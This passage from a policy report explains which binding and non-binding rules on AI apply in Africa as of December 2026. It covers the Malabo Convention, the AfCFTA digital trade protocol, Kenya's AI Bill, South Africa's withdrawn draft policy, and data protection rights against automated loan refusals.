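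CIPIT also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a non-binding text has no effect. In 2013 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted a model law on access to information. The model law was not binding, but CIPIT reports that it informed later national statutes. An AU strategy could influence legislation in the same way, although governments can drop non-binding texts once political attention shifts.

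### How to check a headline about an African AI law

Four questions will usually show whether a new AU text on AI is binding:

1. Which organ acted? A technical committee prepares texts, and an expert panel only advises. The Executive Council and the Assembly can bind member states, so their involvement makes a binding rule possible but does not prove that there is one.
2. By what verb? "Endorsed", "approved" and "adopted" do not settle the matter. It is more informative if the text calls itself a regulation or directive, or if it is a treaty that states can sign.
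3. Who must do what? A binding text normally gives someone a definite duty. In the AI strategy's case, the Council asked states to "support" implementation.
4. Who has ratified it? A claim that a treaty binds the whole AU needs 55 ratifications behind it. The AI strategy has none because it is not a treaty. An AU regulation would not need any, so a lack of ratifications rules out a binding treaty but not every kind of binding rule.

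## Which rules on AI apply in Africa today?

As of early December 2026, the binding rules that affect AI in Africa are mostly national laws on other subjects, especially data protection. No AU treaty deals specifically with AI, and no African state appears to have an act in force whose main subject is AI. Several governments are working on bills or policies, but two of the best-known efforts, in Kenya and South Africa, had setbacks during 2026.

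### The Malabo Convention

The Malabo Convention is the AU treaty in force that comes closest to regulating AI. It covers electronic transactions, personal data protection and cybersecurity. Vellum's *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance* explains that states joining it must set up independent data protection authorities and criminalise a wide range of cyber offences.

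The Assembly adopted the convention in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification, the last one needed, on 9 May 2023, and the convention entered into force on 8 June, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*.

An African Union (2024) status list dated 8 July 2024 shows sixteen parties: Angola, Cape Verde, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Mauritania, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Niger, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Togo and Zambia. Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified. Kenya, Egypt, Ethiopia and Morocco had done neither.

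The number may have risen since then. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gave 16 in October 2025, but the Youth Democracy Cohort, which argues for ratification, gives 20 for 2026. Without a newer AU list to confirm the higher figure, 16 is the safer one. Kenya may have started to join, since Vellum calls accession a "decisive move", but *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026) reported in September that campaigners were still pressing for it.

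Chatham House blames the slow progress partly on the convention's structure, which combines three subjects that African countries have generally put in separate laws. Those countries also define cybercrime differently and have different standards for evidence.

Article 14(5) is the most important clause for AI. It prohibits decisions that have legal effects for a person, or affect them significantly, if those decisions rest solely on automated processing of data meant to evaluate personal aspects. The clause could cover an algorithm that refuses credit or rejects a job applicant. It would not cover a tool that diagnoses crop diseases, because the tool doesn't evaluate a person, and it may not cover a system that only advises a human decision-maker.

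The convention binds states, so a person in Senegal or Ghana would normally rely on the national data protection act that gives effect to it.

### The Digital Trade Protocol

A second treaty, the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade*, covers new technology in more detail but does not appear to be in force. It is part of the agreement that created the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). The Assembly adopted the protocol on 18 February 2024. According to Biometric Update's *AU Protocol on Digital Trade expected to boost DPI in Africa*, heads of state adopted its eight annexes in February 2025, including one that covers AI and other advanced technologies.

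The protocol needs 22 ratifications to take effect. In March 2026, the University of Cape Town's *Trade Talks Africa* (2026) reported that ratification was incomplete and that 22 countries had yet to sign. That number may be a misstatement of the ratification threshold. In July, the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026) listed faster ratification as its first demand, and there is no sign that the protocol has taken effect since. Once it does, states that have ratified it will have five years to align their laws with it.

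Article 34 commits states to develop governance frameworks for the ethical, safe and responsible use of emerging and advanced technologies, but only "as appropriate", which leaves each government a lot of room. Article 24 is more definite and bars a state from demanding the source code of another member's software, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling it. A regulator or court can still demand the code for a specific investigation or audit. Ghana, for example, could not make a Kenyan company hand over its credit-scoring code before entering the market, but it could ask for the code after a complaint.

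The annex on emerging and advanced technologies goes further. Under Article 12 of the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025), states "shall adopt or maintain" technical standards and regulations so that businesses use these technologies safely, responsibly and ethically in digital trade. States must also:

- harmonise their standards and regulations with one another
- take a risk-based approach "or any other relevant approach"
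- check whether existing rules can already deal with a risk
- avoid restrictions greater than necessary
- notify the other parties of new laws

This would be the closest thing Africa has to a continental treaty on AI, and its wording is much firmer than the strategy's. But it would bind states rather than companies, and only in digital trade. It also has a broad exception for public policy aims such as safety, health and security. Disputes would go through the free trade area's state-to-state procedure, which a customer harmed by an AI system could not use.

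### Resolution 473 and other continental texts

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, adopted Resolution 473 on AI and other new technologies in February 2021. The Commission called on states to make the development and use of AI compatible with the rights in the Charter and to work towards a legal and ethical framework for governing it. It also committed to studying the subject. The resolution does not bind states, though it could help to interpret their existing duties under the Charter.

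The AU does not appear to have published a draft AI treaty since 2024, or a draft of the model legislation that the strategy proposes.

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The treaty could matter for people who label data for AI systems or work through platforms. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* recommends that African states ratify it, because none of the national AI strategies its researchers assessed explicitly addresses these workers' conditions.

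### Regional rules

No regional economic community appears to have binding rules specifically on AI. Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan law and technology organisation, describes the data framework of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) as the only binding regional one in Africa. Its core is a 2010 act on personal data protection, which restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, so the act now covers fewer countries.

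Ministers of the East African Community issued a declaration on AI in 2026, but it is a political commitment and is not binding.

### Does any African state have an AI law?

There is no evidence that any African state has an AI-specific act in force. This is clearest in Kenya, where Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide, states that no dedicated AI legislation is in force. The absence of such an act is less certain in small states whose official gazettes are hard to search.

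Africa does have some binding rules on AI. In 2021, Mauritius's financial regulator issued rules for firms that use robotic or AI systems to give investment advice. The rules bind the firms the regulator licenses, but they cover only that service and come under a general financial services law.

Lawyers Hub's Africa AI Governance Index 2026 gives the broadest count of national policies. Its 97 researchers, working in their own countries, scored 54 states on 80 indicators, covering every AU member except the Sahrawi Republic. About 15 states had adopted a formal national AI framework, another 24 were drafting one, and about 15 had done neither.

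These frameworks are mainly strategies and policies, so the figure of 15 is not a count of AI laws. Researchers who know a country well can find documents that outsiders miss. But different people scored different countries, so small gaps between two countries' scores may not mean much. The overall pattern is more convincing, with every part of the continent scoring highest on strategy and vision and lowest on implementation and impact.

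The table shows the latest known stage in six countries that are often mentioned in discussions of African AI law:

| Country | Latest known stage | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | A committee advised the Senate not to proceed with the AI Bill | December 2026 |
| South Africa | Officials were redrafting a withdrawn policy, and MPs were considering a dedicated act | November 2026 |
| Ethiopia | A draft AI law had been tabled | June 2026 |
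| Morocco | The government was considering a law on AI, data and digital identity | June 2026 |
| Egypt | The government had issued guidelines and was considering legislation | June 2026 |
| Nigeria | The government was considering legislation | June 2026 |

The last four entries come from the allAfrica analysis by Yilma and Mutung'u, and any of those countries may have taken further steps since then. None appears to have passed an AI law.

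Other governments have chosen softer instruments. In June 2026, Libya's Government of National Unity adopted an AI ethics charter and a strategy for 2026 to 2030 (Whitehead, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*, 2026). Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026). Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026). An agency can have more practical effect than a charter, but it can only enforce duties created by law.

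### Kenya's AI Bill

Kenya's bill shows what an African AI law might contain. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored it, the Senate published it on 19 February 2026, and it had its first reading on 2 April. It would create an AI Commissioner who could register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the rules. A separate AI Authority would set standards and run "sandboxes", in which start-ups can test products under supervision.

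Penalties would include fines of up to 5 million Kenyan shillings or a percentage of annual turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as making harmful deepfakes. Companies would also have to tell users what a system is for, what its limits are, and how far it makes decisions automatically.

The bill then moved to the second reading stage, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a Kenyan bill-tracking site, but the page lists no vote. In October the Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee thought the fines, criminal liability and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi finds the worry reasonable because many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have no legal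 department.

On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that a Kenyan Senate committee thought legislation should wait for a national AI policy. The committee's recommendation does not by itself end the bill, and it is unclear whether the full Senate has voted on it. Even if the Senate overrules the committee, the bill must pass several more stages before it reaches the president.

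Kenya could also get a different bill. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office* reports that when the government launched its AI strategy in March 2025, the ICT minister, William Kabogo, promised to send Parliament an AI bill within four months. Senator Nyamu's bill did not come from his ministry, which began work on a national policy in November 2025.

### South Africa's withdrawn policy

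South Africa had a draft national AI policy but no bill. The cabinet approved the draft for public comment, and the government published it in the official gazette on 10 April 2026. The news site News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist, probably because an AI tool had invented them. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April.

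*Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report by the government news agency SAnews, mostly calls the document a policy but once calls it a "bill". People make the same kind of mistake when they call the AU strategy a law.

South Africa's formal withdrawal of its draft AI policy took until June. The cabinet approved the withdrawal early that month (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and a gazette notice of 12 June completed it (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026).

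South Africa's new draft AI policy should reach the cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that, as van Rooyen reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). It is unclear whether the drafters met the November deadline. That month they told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). MPs were also considering a dedicated AI act, but it was still only an idea in committee and is probably years from taking effect.

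### How existing laws cover a refused loan

Data protection acts already give people some rights against automated decisions. Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act limits decisions based solely on automated profiling, including profiling of a person's creditworthiness. Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act, 2023, and section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act, 2019, grant similar rights.

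Suppose a customer in Nairobi applies for a loan through an app. The lender's software analyses the customer's repayment history and phone data and refuses the loan within seconds, without any employee looking at the application.

Section 35 gives the customer a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or significantly affects them. This right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for entering into a contract or the customer has consented. The lender would probably rely on one of these and might succeed.

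After making such a decision, the lender must notify the customer in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that the decision was solely automated. The customer can then ask the lender to reconsider, or to make a new decision that is not solely automated, and the lender must reply in writing with the outcome. Under general regulations issued in 2021, the lender must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and process data in a way that eliminates bias and discriminatory effects.

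If the lender ignores the request, the customer can complain to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which has ninety days to investigate and conclude the case. The commissioner can order the lender to correct a breach and can fine it up to 5 million shillings or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. A customer who suffers damage because of a breach can claim compensation, and either side can appeal to the High Court.

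None of this guarantees a loan, because a human may look at the same data and refuse again. A lender could also argue that section 35 does not apply because an employee approved the refusal, though the argument would be weak if that employee approved every refusal without reading it.

In Nigeria, the customer would complain to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. Even where an exception allows the automated decision, section 37 requires the lender to provide safeguards, including the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

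The AU strategy adds nothing to the lender's duties in either country. The customer could quote the strategy's principle against discrimination in a complaint, but the regulator would need to find a breach of national law. The Malabo Convention does not help the customer much either, because neither Kenya nor Nigeria appears to have ratified it.

Kenya's AI Bill would give an AI Commissioner power to audit lending software. The Commissioner could compare thousands of decisions to check whether the software refuses women or people from one region more often than others, which a single customer cannot see. Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions must remain accountable for outcomes when they use algorithms in lending or hiring. The existing act supports that view because it places duties on the lender, not the software.

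### Should African states copy the EU?

The Kenyan and Ethiopian drafts follow the EU's risk-based approach of banning AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk and setting requirements for less dangerous ones. In the allAfrica analysis, Yilma and Mutung'u agree that Africa needs AI legislation but give two reasons not to copy Europe's.

Many African states do not enforce the technology laws they already have. Some have passed data protection acts without setting up a regulator, and others have an underfunded regulator. An AI act could also go unenforced. In addition, EU rules suit mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and people who know their rights. Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to find out first how companies and public services use AI in their countries, who controls the data, and who bears the harm. For example, automated content moderation works poorly in African languages,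 and a law written for Europe might not address this.

In October 2026 the telecoms company Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans made a related case, calling for phased regulation built around African conditions, as Whitehead reported in *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation* (2026). They may be right, but Vodacom would have to comply with any strict new law, so it has an interest in a slow timetable. Gichana (2026) criticises the Kenyan bill in *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, writing that Kenya is proposing hard rules while most countries are moving towards flexible principles.

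Borrowing from the EU also has advantages. A small ministry can save years by starting from a finished text, and African companies that sell AI systems in Europe have to follow the EU AI Act anyway. Similar laws across Africa would also be easier to harmonise, and the digital trade annex would require harmonisation. Waiting has drawbacks too, since rejecting the Kenyan bill, as Ngugi points out, did not solve the problems the bill was meant to address.

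The objection about enforcement is the more serious of the two, but it applies equally to a law written entirely in Africa. Data protection also shows that a rule taken from abroad can be useful. Section 35 of Kenya's act closely resembles a provision of the EU's data protection regulation, and the borrower who was refused a loan can use it now because Kenya has a working regulator. A country without one would gain little from either kind of law until it paid for staff to enforce it.
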